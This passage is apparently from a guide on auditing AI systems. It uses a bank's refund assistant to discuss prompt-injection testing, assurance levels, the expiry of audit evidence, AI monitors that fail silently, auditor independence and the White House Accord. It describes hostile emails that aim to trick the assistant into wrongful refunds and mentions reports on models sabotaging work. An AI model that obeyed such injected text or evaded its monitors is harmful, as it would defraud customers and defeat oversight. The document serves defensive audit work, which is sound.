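For some serious harms, the tolerable failure rate is too low to confirm with this method. Suppose the bank would accept an injected email exposing another customer's records at most once in ten years, and expects 1,000 such attempts a year. The tolerable rate is then one in 10,000, and to support it the auditors would need about 30,000 different attacks with no successes, more than anyone is likely to write. The bank can only meet such a target with a control that does not depend on the model, such as a permission that prevents the assistant from accessing other customers' records.

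### What the test report has to record

The bank will change the assistant and want to know whether the results still hold, and other auditors may want to rely on the test. Both need complete records of every attempt, and they also need to know what was counted. The table lists what a report needs to be reusable, with cases where leaving something out would have misled the reader.

| What to record | A case where it mattered |
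|---|---|
| Which model answered each request | Opus 4.8 answered most requests in the coding test of Fable 5.1 |
| The settings in force, checked in the logs | Gray Swan labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking", but a changed default had switched thinking on |
| The number of different texts and of attempts with each | 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but 31 of 40 scenarios fell |
| Which attempts the rate leaves out | In a browser test, Anthropic counted only the attacks that each model encountered |
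| What the attackers knew | One hidden check failed 76% of the time against attackers who did not know about it, and 95% against those who did |
| How the testers decided that an attack had succeeded | A program that Nasr and colleagues built learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, without a real success |
| Where the attacks came from, and when | Opus 5's rate more than doubled between two versions of a test |

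For the bank, an attack should count as successful if the refund tool receives a request that the customer's real transactions do not justify. Code can check this against the ledger, which avoids the errors that another model could add as judge. The report should give separate counts of the hostile emails that passed the filter, those that led the model to request a refund, and those that ended in a payment, because a change to the model could alter only the second count.

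The report should also give the tolerable rate and the date the bank set it, so readers can see that it predates the results. If the bank's engineers receive all the hostile texts, they can tune the filter to catch those, and next year's score will rise whether or not the filter has improved. The auditors should give them enough examples to fix the faults, keep the rest for the next test, and add new texts written by people who have studied the repaired filter.

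## How much confidence an audit gives, and for how long

Suppose the bank's auditors have read the code behind the refund caps, compared six months of refunds with the ledger, and sent the assistant 165 different hostile texts, none of which produced a wrongful refund. The board now wants to know how sure the auditors are, and whether it can still rely on their findings in the autumn.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

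ISAE 3000, the IAASB's international standard for assurance engagements, defines reasonable and limited assurance by the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated (wrong by enough to matter to its readers). For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, but still does enough to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

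A reasonable assurance conclusion is worded positively: "In our opinion, the bank complied, in all material respects, with the refund criteria." A limited assurance conclusion is worded negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the bank did not comply." A director could easily read these as the same verdict, but an auditor who had checked very little could also say that nothing had come to their attention. The standard therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work and to warn that the assurance is substantially lower. Limited assurance can range from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable, so readers need that summary to judge how much confidence a particular conclusion deserves.

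Even reasonable assurance is not absolute, because auditors test selectively, internal controls have inherent limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Under ISAE 3000, auditors ordinarily cannot put a number on the level of assurance. A 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore not "95% assurance". It allows for chance in the sample, but not for the possibility that the hostile texts were unlike real attacks or that an engineer gave the auditors the wrong log.

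Auditors cannot make up for a vague criterion by offering limited assurance, because criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are unsuitable for the other. But they can give separate conclusions at different levels in one report. This suits the assistant because the evidence for its refund cap is much stronger than the evidence for its email filter.

### Are controls auditable and outputs not?

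LBMC, an accounting firm that also sells AI advice, draws the line elsewhere. According to LBMC's *Can We Truly Audit AI?*, outside auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around generative AI but not on its outputs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable assurance on a statement requires enough evidence that it is complete, accurate and free from material misstatement.
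2. The output of generative AI can vary.
3. An auditor therefore cannot be confident that the output will be complete and accurate.
4. An auditor can check the controls around the model, such as whether the prompt was safe from tampering and whether staff carried out the required reviews.
5. Reasonable assurance is therefore possible on the controls but not on the outputs.

Step 3 is sound for future outputs, but auditors do not give conclusions about the future performance of controls either. Past outputs are a fixed record. The log contains every refund that the assistant requested from January to June, and the ledger shows which ones were justified, so the auditors can check them all. The assistant's replies to customers are harder to audit, because two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a reply was misleading. LBMC's caution makes more sense for these replies, although variation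 alone does not prevent an audit, because auditors already sample the work of inconsistent clerks.

The distinction also does not hold for the filter, which is a control but works by producing a model's output. Steps 2 and 3 would rule out reasonable assurance on it, while step 5 would allow it. Assurance on controls also may not answer the board's question. LBMC focuses on policy, training, suppliers, access and change management, and acknowledges that prompt injection is hard to mitigate. The bank could do well in all five areas and still pay refunds to attackers.

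The levels in this table depend on whether the auditors can identify every case that a statement covers and establish the right answer for each. The levels are judgements, since ISAE 3000 does not address these cases.

| Statement | Cases it covers | Source of the right answer | Strongest realistic level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund from January to June exceeded €200 | Every payment in the ledger | The amount paid | Reasonable |
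| Every refund matched a real charge | Every payment in the ledger | The customer's account | Reasonable |
| Replies described the fee policy correctly | Every reply in the log | Reviewers who compare a sample with the policy | Reasonable if reviewers mostly agree |
| Hostile texts like those tested rarely cause a wrongful refund | An open-ended set, represented by the test texts | The customer's account | Limited |
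| Nobody can trick the assistant | Everything that anyone could write | None | No assurance |

### Four levels for AI developers

The two traditional levels do not show how far the auditors relied on the company's word. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels that make this explicit. The levels are designed for audits of companies that develop the most capable models, so they apply more directly to the bank's model provider than to the bank.

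| Level and duration | Access | Reliance on the company's word | What an audit can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several model versions through a programming interface, and a few internal documents | Heavy; auditors take most statements at face value | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
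| 2, moderate: months at least | Some of the models' internals, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Moderate; auditors assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high: several years | All models in full, and authority to examine anything | Low; auditors assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
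| 4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Minimal; the methods should work even if the company tries to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for developers of advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected level 2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but that with large investments level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. They roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars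 a year.

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) also compares level 1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. Brundage founded the institute, AVERI, to promote independent safety audits. His *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute's pilot audits as plans, so the higher levels were at that point designs not yet based on experience.

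Level 1 and ISAE 3000 both use the term "limited assurance", but they require different evidence. At level 1, auditors may accept a company's statements about how it trained a model. Under ISAE 3000, such statements are never sufficient on their own, so an auditor without other evidence would have to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. The higher AI levels also combine stronger evidence with a scope that covers the whole company. ISAE 3000 keeps strength and scope separate, so the bank's auditors can give reasonable assurance on a single refund cap. The bank could still usefully copy the table's last column by listing what its own audit could not have detected.

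A model provider may instead quote a security level, which grades its defences, whereas an assurance level grades confidence in a claim about them. A provider might have excellent defences that no outsider has checked, or an auditor might be almost certain that its defences are poor. RAND, an American research organisation, published five security levels in 2024 for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. If a provider tells the bank that it is "at level 3", the bank needs to ask which scale it means and who made the assessment.

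### What makes a conclusion out of date

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who reports on a process does not conclude whether the process will keep working. The auditor considers events up to the date of the report and has no duty to test anything afterwards. If a fact emerges later that might have changed the report, the auditor may have to discuss it with the bank or take other action.

An audit conclusion about January to June remains valid for that period, because later events can't change how the controls performed then. But the board mostly wants to know about August, and the conclusion is useful for that only if the assistant and the attacks on it are still much the same. A conclusion about the refund cap may stay useful for years. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a developer's AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks, because even a small change to a filter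 or a tool can alter the risk.

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| The provider releases a new model version | Every test that depended on the model's behaviour | Tests of the caps, ledger check and permissions |
| An engineer edits the system instructions, even just to make replies friendlier | Tests of how the model responds to hostile text | Tests of the fixed rules, and of the filter if it reads emails before the model does |
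| The assistant gets a tool for changing customers' addresses | The estimate of what an attack could cost, since a thief could now redirect a bank card | Tests of the refund caps |
| Someone invents a new kind of attack | The assumption that the test texts resemble real attacks | Tests of the fixed rules, unless the attack targets them |

### Validity conditions and reviews after a change

A validity condition is something that has to stay the same for readers to keep relying on a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certificate list its conditions, such as the model version and safety settings, and define which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the review is complete.

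They also propose checking more often the things that change faster. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for settings and model behaviour. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger recertification. If even a trivial edit voids the bank's report, the bank will rarely have a valid one, but if only a major release does, the report may remain valid after several dangerous edits.

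*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) suggests avoiding both extremes by listing, for each piece of evidence, the components it depends on and how strongly it depends on each. The effect of a component change on the evidence then depends on the size of the change and the strength of that dependence.

| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
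| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence cannot be used for new decisions until someone repeats the test, although it can support an existing approval until a set deadline. A major model update would invalidate the results of the 165 hostile texts but would not affect the tests of the refund cap. If evidence has no list of dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest, which gives the bank a good reason to keep the lists complete.

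The scheme depends on people grading changes correctly. A provider might describe an update as minor even though it makes the model much easier to trick. Srivastava also notes that the rules do not account for many small patches adding up. A new attack can undermine the evidence even when no component has changed, so the bank would have to list new attacks as a separate trigger and set an expiry date in case it does not hear about one.

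Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented refund agent much like the bank's. None of 25 forced attempts to pay an excessive refund succeeds, but the upper bound is 13.7%. This exceeds the agreed limit of 10%, so the claim stays unresolved. After engineers add an independent check, none of 60 attempts succeeds and the bound falls to 6.0%. (Both bounds are slightly higher than the one-sided formula gives because Srivastava uses two-sided intervals.) The resulting approval lasts 30 days, but ends early if an excessive refund goes through, a monitoring drill fails, or the version of the model, tool or authorisation service changes.

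The bank could usefully copy the expiry terms but not the 10% limit, because the refund check is ordinary code and should reject every excessive refund. Srivastava presents the method as a specification and has not tested whether it leads to better decisions.

### Has anyone tried continuous assurance on a live agent?

Continuous assurance goes further than monitoring by using new evidence to update a conclusion about whether the system still meets its criteria. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a similar principle, runtime assurance, because an agent that retains information between sessions may no longer behave as it did at approval. If the bank's assistant kept notes on its customers, an attacker could plant a false note in March and use it to claim a refund in May, even if no engineer had changed anything.

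Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, address agents built by staff who are not engineers. They describe one in the legal department of a large aerospace company, where nobody could say how the company would notice if the agent stopped working correctly. They propose first mapping everything the agent depends on and writing a "readiness contract", a list of minimum conditions such as access to the right documents and a named owner. Automated checks then test these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes.

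Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor from a customised version of ChatGPT and tested it on six scenarios they had written themselves. Its findings matched what they expected in all six, including one where it correctly reported that it could not verify whether a source was up to date. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The prototype also runs continuously only if someone connects it to a scheduler. Their checks concern reliability more than security, so an assistant could have current documents, working tools and a named owner and still follow instructions in a hostile email.

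*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests a more automated system, which judges whether a company can still rely on an AI program that searches code for bugs. The system ties each piece of evidence to the model, prompt and other settings that produced it. When one of these changes, the system sets the old evidence aside and changes its verdict to "Inconclusive" until it receives evidence that matches the new setup. This is a sensible default, because many organisations would leave the last favourable result on display.

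The researchers used stored records from 80 runs on a toy programming problem, with two older OpenAI models. On a single computer, the system recalculated its verdict in about a millisecond, and recalculating 1,000 separate cases took 1.62 seconds. These times exclude collecting new evidence, which would be the slow part for the bank. After a model update, the bank could learn almost instantly that its old results no longer applied, but someone would still have to test the new model. The system also responds only to changes it can detect, so it could miss a provider replacing a model under the same name.

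Combining many results into one score can also hide a serious failure. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026), which describes an earlier version of the same approach, gives the example of an invented firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. Prompt injection succeeds in three of ten attempts, and the group of controls against it fails its threshold. But good scores for file labelling, logging and other data controls raise the weighted total to 81.8%, just above the firm's 80% threshold, so the overall result is "Green with Exceptions".

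The weights allow even worse results. If the firm labelled all its files correctly, injection could succeed in six of ten attempts and the total would still be just over 80%, even though correct labelling does not make up for an attack that usually works. The later system lets an organisation make some controls mandatory, so that failing one fails the whole assessment. The bank would need to make a control mandatory whenever the other controls could not contain its failure.

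These evaluations used an invented agent, six scenarios, stored records and a fictitious firm, and none took place on a live system. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of research on validating AI agents, finds a similar gap in the wider research, where most papers on monitoring describe individual safeguards but not a complete chain from requirements to evidence that an auditor could use. The bank can adopt the simpler ideas now, such as listing dependencies and withdrawing old results after a change, because they are ordinary record-keeping. It has much less reason to trust a dashboard that is supposed to show whether the assistant is secure at any moment.

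### When the monitor is also an AI

The bank might use a second model to read the assistant's log and raise an alert when an email looks like an attack. If alerts fall from 40 a week to five, there may be fewer attacks, or the provider may have updated the second model and made it worse at spotting them. A conventional program often stops or reports an error when it breaks, but a weakened AI monitor can keep producing plausible reports.

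Levy and Berger acknowledge that their own prototype is vulnerable to the drift and tool failures it is supposed to detect. They suggest fixed test suites, several agents that check one another, and records from the platform that hosts the auditor, but leave all three to future work. Agents that check one another may miss the same problems if they share a model. The Singapore Consensus recommends that monitoring run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. At the bank, the monitor should therefore read the tool calls and payments themselves, not the assistant's summary of them.

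Adding a third model to monitor the second would not solve the problem, because the third would also need checking. The final check has to be one that the bank can do without a model. Ordinary code can compare every payment with the ledger and count refunds by the hour, and a member of staff can regularly insert known hostile emails into a test copy of the log to see whether the monitor flags them. A few such drills give little assurance. In Srivastava's invented example, a monitoring process passes all ten of its drills, but the 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 69%. An AI monitor is therefore most useful for finding suspicious emails that people would never have time to read, and the bank should not treat a lack of alerts as evidence that all is well.

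### A model conclusion for the bank

The auditors could write their conclusion on the assistant like this, if an engineer had switched off the ledger check for nine days in March:

> We examined the controls over refunds paid by the customer-service assistant from January 1 to June 30, 2026, including the bank's program, instructions, documents and access settings. We did not examine controls at the model provider or the cloud company. In our opinion, program code allowed the assistant to open only the record of the customer whose email it was answering, rejected every refund above €200, and limited each customer's refunds to €400 a month. We accept no failures of these controls. Code also compared every refund with the account ledger, except from March 9 to 17, when the check was off. We checked all refunds from those nine days and found none without a real charge. This part of our report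 gives reasonable assurance. On July 6, we sent 165 different hostile texts to the version then in use, in emails, attachments and retrieved pages. None caused a wrongful refund. The bank had set a tolerable rate of 1.8% beforehand, and nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that texts of these kinds succeed more often than that. This part gives limited assurance, which is substantially lower. The July result is valid only until September 30, 2026. It expires earlier if anyone changes the model, instructions, filter, tools or data sources, if a new kind of attack becomes known, if the bank receives more than 1,000 hostile emails in a month, or if an email causes a wrongful refund. If a cap, permission or ledger check changes, our findings about it no longer apply until someone has tested it again. The head of customer service will report any of these events to the board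 within two working days.

The scope comes first so that no director assumes the auditors inspected the provider. The auditors can use the positive form for the fixed rules because they had the code, the settings and a complete record of payments. They accept no failures because the bank's loss calculation depends on the €200 cap.

The exception for March makes this a qualified conclusion, which auditors can give under ISAE 3000 when a problem is material but not pervasive. If the check had been off for most of the half-year and had affected refunds widely, the auditors might have had to give an adverse conclusion, which says that the bank did not meet the criteria. If they had been unable to tell whether it did because logs were missing, they would have had to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one.

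The hostile texts support only limited assurance because they stand in for attacks that nobody has written yet. The auditors also ran the test on one day in July, so the result does not apply to earlier versions of the assistant. The 1.8% rate comes from the €5,000 monthly loss limit and an assumed 1,000 hostile emails a month, so the result is no longer reliable if more than 1,000 arrive in a month. It is also no longer reliable after a single wrongful refund, even though the rate allows for a few, because an attacker who has found a text that works can send it again.

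The September date is a judgement, and no research shows that three months is right. If the provider updates its model every month, the bank should choose a shorter period. The head of customer service has the duty to report changes because the auditors stop testing once they issue their report. That person can report an edited instruction or a new tool, but not an unannounced model update or an unnoticed attack, so the expiry date is the only protection against those.

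## Who audits, with what skills and what access

The bank's board can rely on its auditors' conclusion only if the auditors had the independence to report bad news, the competence to test the assistant, and enough access to judge it. Strengthening one of these conditions often weakens another.

### Three qualities that pull against each other

Auditors are independent if they have no reason to prefer one result over another and nobody can stop them from reporting what they find. The bank's internal auditors are fairly independent of the customer-service department because they report to the board. An outside auditor is independent of the bank's hierarchy but still wants the bank's business next year. Someone who designed the injection filter is not independent when testing it, whoever employs them.

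Auditing this assistant takes two skills that few people have together. Someone good at attacking language models may not know how to check that a log is complete, while an experienced auditor who can check the log may test the filter with a two-year-old list of attacks and trust the result.

Access means being able to examine code, settings and logs, and to question the people who work with them. An employee can read the logs from the start and knows which engineers will answer frankly, but depends on the bank for pay. An outside auditor is less dependent on the bank but sees mostly what the bank chooses to show. Sending logs to an audit firm also gives thieves a second place to steal the customer complaints and working attacks they contain.

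Competence can also conflict with independence. The engineers who built the assistant know it best, but an engineer who moves to internal audit may end up checking their own work. Banks address this with cooling-off periods, during which new auditors do not audit their former projects.

These conflicts are sharper at a model provider. A thief who copies the model weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards, so the provider has good reason to withhold evidence that outside auditors would need. Most research on the problem therefore concerns developers of advanced AI, though much of it also applies to the bank.

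### Internal audit at AI developers

In a 2024 article in *Risk Analysis*, Jonas Schuett argued that these developers need an internal audit function. According to Gomez and colleagues' summary, Schuett thought it could give structured assurance over organisational risks that model tests do not cover. Schuett also expected difficulties, including release delays, a shortage of technical expertise, and trouble staying independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

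Gomez and colleagues turn this argument into four design choices: what to audit, who does the work, how often, and with what information. They rate the options using professional standards and examples from other industries, so the ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They distinguish three levels of audit scope.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
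|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal dangerous abilities and safeguards block harmful outputs | Fast, as attack methods and models change | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response, protection of the weights | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who approves releases, who can stop them, how bad news reaches the board | Slowly | Low | Low |

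Audit findings about governance stay valid the longest, but they are the furthest removed from the harm. The credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. An audit of governance alone could therefore have been favourable. An audit of the systems might have found the missing patches. At an AI developer, a systems audit can establish whether staff would notice a successful jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

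Gomez and colleagues rate a combined audit of all three levels as the most durable, because controls at one level can reveal or make up for a failure at another. This argument is only partly convincing, because a new attack can make an earlier test of the model out of date even if the audit's findings about the board's powers remain valid. The combined audit is also among the most expensive options.

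The bank can divide its work in the same way. Its auditors already have most of the skills to examine the refund caps, permissions and logs, but they need scarcer skills to test the model's resistance to hostile emails.

### Employees, outsiders or both

An in-house audit team builds up knowledge of the company, follows up on earlier findings and keeps sensitive information inside the company. People outside may still see its work as the company auditing itself. A fully outsourced function is quick to set up and brings experience from other clients, but sensitive information has to leave the company or the auditors have to work without it. Conflicts of interest are also more likely if the provider sells consulting or software to the company it audits.

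An organisation can change this choice later. Gomez and colleagues cite the British bank Monzo, which outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later split the work between its own staff and outsiders, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

They favour co-sourcing, a shared arrangement in which the company employs a chief audit executive, who sets the plan and reports to the board, and hires outside specialists for particular jobs. The most sensitive material can stay with the employees. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging work, it relied mainly on the company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them.

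That example also shows that if employees choose what the outside specialists see, readers may trust a co-sourced report because of the outside name even though the specialists verified little of it. The report should therefore state which evidence the specialists examined themselves. At the bank, outside attackers could test the filter while internal auditors read the customer logs, as long as the attackers choose their own texts and report their results directly to the board.

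### How often to audit

Organizations usually audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk ones every one to two years, and low-risk ones every two to three. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. At that pace, a developer would release about three more models between annual audits.

Quarterly audits would keep up better, but they are rare even in dangerous industries because each one takes weeks of preparation, interviews and follow-up. Answering auditors' questions also often takes time from the engineers who would fix the faults. Schuett calls the result of too many audits "assurance fatigue". Gomez and colleagues would reserve frequent audits for fast-changing areas and for the period after a serious incident.

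A shorter review of six to eight weeks can deal with an unexpected problem, but it gives only limited assurance and still takes up to half of the 110 days between releases. Automated checks are faster, but someone also has to check that they work correctly.

Revising the audit plan takes much less work than doing more audits, and most of that work falls to the chief audit executive. Internal audit standards require a risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattackers who used its model but still closely directed operations themselves. By November, the company had found a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. An annual plan written that summer would have had the wrong priority for this risk within months.

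### What developers had promised by 2025

Few developers had publicly committed to anything like this. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

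Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, with five steps in between. Vague wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm promise. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

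Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve policies on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low scores. The table gives the overall and audit scores for eight of the companies.

| Company | Overall | Internal audit | Outside audit | What its policy offered on audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
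| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% | Outside reviews of procedure about once a year, and internal compliance reviews |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% | Annual outside audits and internal audits, both of compliance with the policy |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% | Governance reviews by unnamed bodies, possible use of outside experts |
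| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% | Company-wide internal audit, with unclear coverage of AI risks |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% | Reviews of its own compliance, possible use of outside experts |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% | Outside penetration tests |

The other four companies, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic and Naver, also scored zero on internal audit. Outside audits were more common but often narrow. Anthropic limited its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed its procedure for testing a safeguard without finding out whether the safeguard worked. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression. This is perhaps the most serious gap for readers of those reports, because a company that can hold back bad results can make any evaluation look favourable.

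Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in the companies' policies and did not assess the companies' practices. A large company may well have an internal audit department that is not mentioned in its AI policy, and another may break a commitment that earned it a high score. Anthropic also replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment ended.

The assessment has its own independence problem. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the policy of G42, the company that received the highest score for outside audits. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, which does not remove the conflict but lets readers check whether G42 deserved its 90%.

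### The White House Accord as a live test

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
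2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

This is close to the three lines of defence that many banks use, with an outside auditor added. It would be a considerable change for the six signatories. Stelling and colleagues scored none of them above 25% on internal audit, and scored four of them at 10% or less on having a board committee for risk.

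The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but *Trump's AI Accord* (National Law Review) notes that it sets no penalties and names no supervising agency. It also had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By then, the official list named SpaceX in place of xAI.

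| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

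The order of these dates is a problem because each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. Auditors can usefully spend that month objecting to vague standards, but they could also end up helping to write the standards and then judging the company against their own work. Because the company sets the standards, it can also choose ones that it already meets.

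The auditor's job is also unclear. Reuters quotes the White House as saying that the companies will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", whereas the Accord refers to assessing whether controls work. An auditor who watches the models every day and warns the engineers becomes one of the company's controls. The White House statement may be loosely worded, but each company should define the auditor's role in the contract.

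The Accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor, what qualifications auditors need, how they should test or what they should report, and companies do not have to publish the results. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices among themselves. Stan notes that the auditors also have no deadline. A company could therefore meet all five commitments by the end of January before an auditor has tested any of its controls.

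For the bank, a provider's statement that it "complies with the Accord" would accordingly be weak evidence unless the auditor's report came with it.

### Should there be rules for auditors?

Auditors are among those calling for rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, transparent methods and independent checks on the quality of assessments. Desai worries most that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An assessment firm might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. The firm might even have helped to design the controls it assessed.

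Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Requiring accreditation would bring such firms business and could keep out small research groups that understand the models better. Another auditor's commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), openly says that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them, as well as the public.

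This interest is a reason to examine the proposals closely, but it does not make them wrong. A buyer usually cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one by reading the report, as the dispute over Delve showed. A careless firm can charge less and finish sooner, so without minimum standards, careful firms may have to lower their own standards or leave the market. Desai acknowledges that assurance has to remain affordable for smaller developers.

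National Law Review gives two reasons for leaving methods open. Rules that prescribe particular technical safeguards could soon be obsolete, and companies often know more about the technology than regulators do. A requirement to have effective controls and independent testing should stay relevant longer. A compulsory list of attacks to test could also soon be out of date.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because rules about auditors can stay useful for longer than rules about tests. A rule that bars people from auditing filters they designed will be as sensible in ten years as it is now, but a requirement to send 165 hostile texts might be out of date within months. Governments or professional bodies could first set rules on auditors' qualifications, conflicts of interest and freedom to report bad news, and let auditors choose their methods as long as they explain them.

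*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard is a checklist that sets a baseline for independence, access and transparency. It covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but not to the development process, the code or the people who built the system. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard without learning, for example, that two engineers can approve each other's releases.

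### Who pays, and who checks the auditors

In most audits, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, which can bias the audit even without bribery. An audit firm that wants to keep a client may accept a narrower scope, soften a finding or give the client the benefit of the doubt, and may sincerely believe each decision is reasonable. A company can also approach several firms and hire the one that seems easiest to satisfy.

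Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties to the company, that standard contract terms make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between developers and audit firms in either direction. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

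One such model would collect a fee from every developer and let a separate body assign the auditors. An auditor could then write a harsh report without losing its next contract, but the body would need enough expertise to match auditors to companies, and developers might pressure it instead. Insurers could also pay for audits. An insurer that covers losses from wrongful refunds wants an accurate audit because it loses money if the audit is too generous, but it has little interest in harm that its policy excludes. Governments could pay too, but budgets might be small and auditors might face political pressure. No option is free of influence, so it makes sense to combine changing how auditors are paid with outside checks on their work.

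Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. It could, for example, take a sample of completed audits, read the working papers and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. If an auditor copied the same report for several clients, these reviewers would notice much sooner than a customer would. The reviews would be less useful where experts disagree about how to test a model, because the reviewers would have no agreed method to enforce.

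Bodkin and colleagues mention a related proposal from Hadfield and Clark for governments to license private organisations to verify that developers comply with the rules. Their own paper also includes a review board that oversees auditors and hears appeals from the people being audited. Appeals protect engineers from auditors' mistakes, but the audited company should not control the board, because it could then appeal until it got the result it wanted.

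The bank can act without waiting for any of these bodies. The board's audit committee, rather than the head of customer service, can choose the outside testers, agree the fee before they start and receive their full report directly. A multi-year contract that managers cannot end early would make it safer for the testers to report bad news, though the bank should change testers from time to time.

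### The skills an audit team needs

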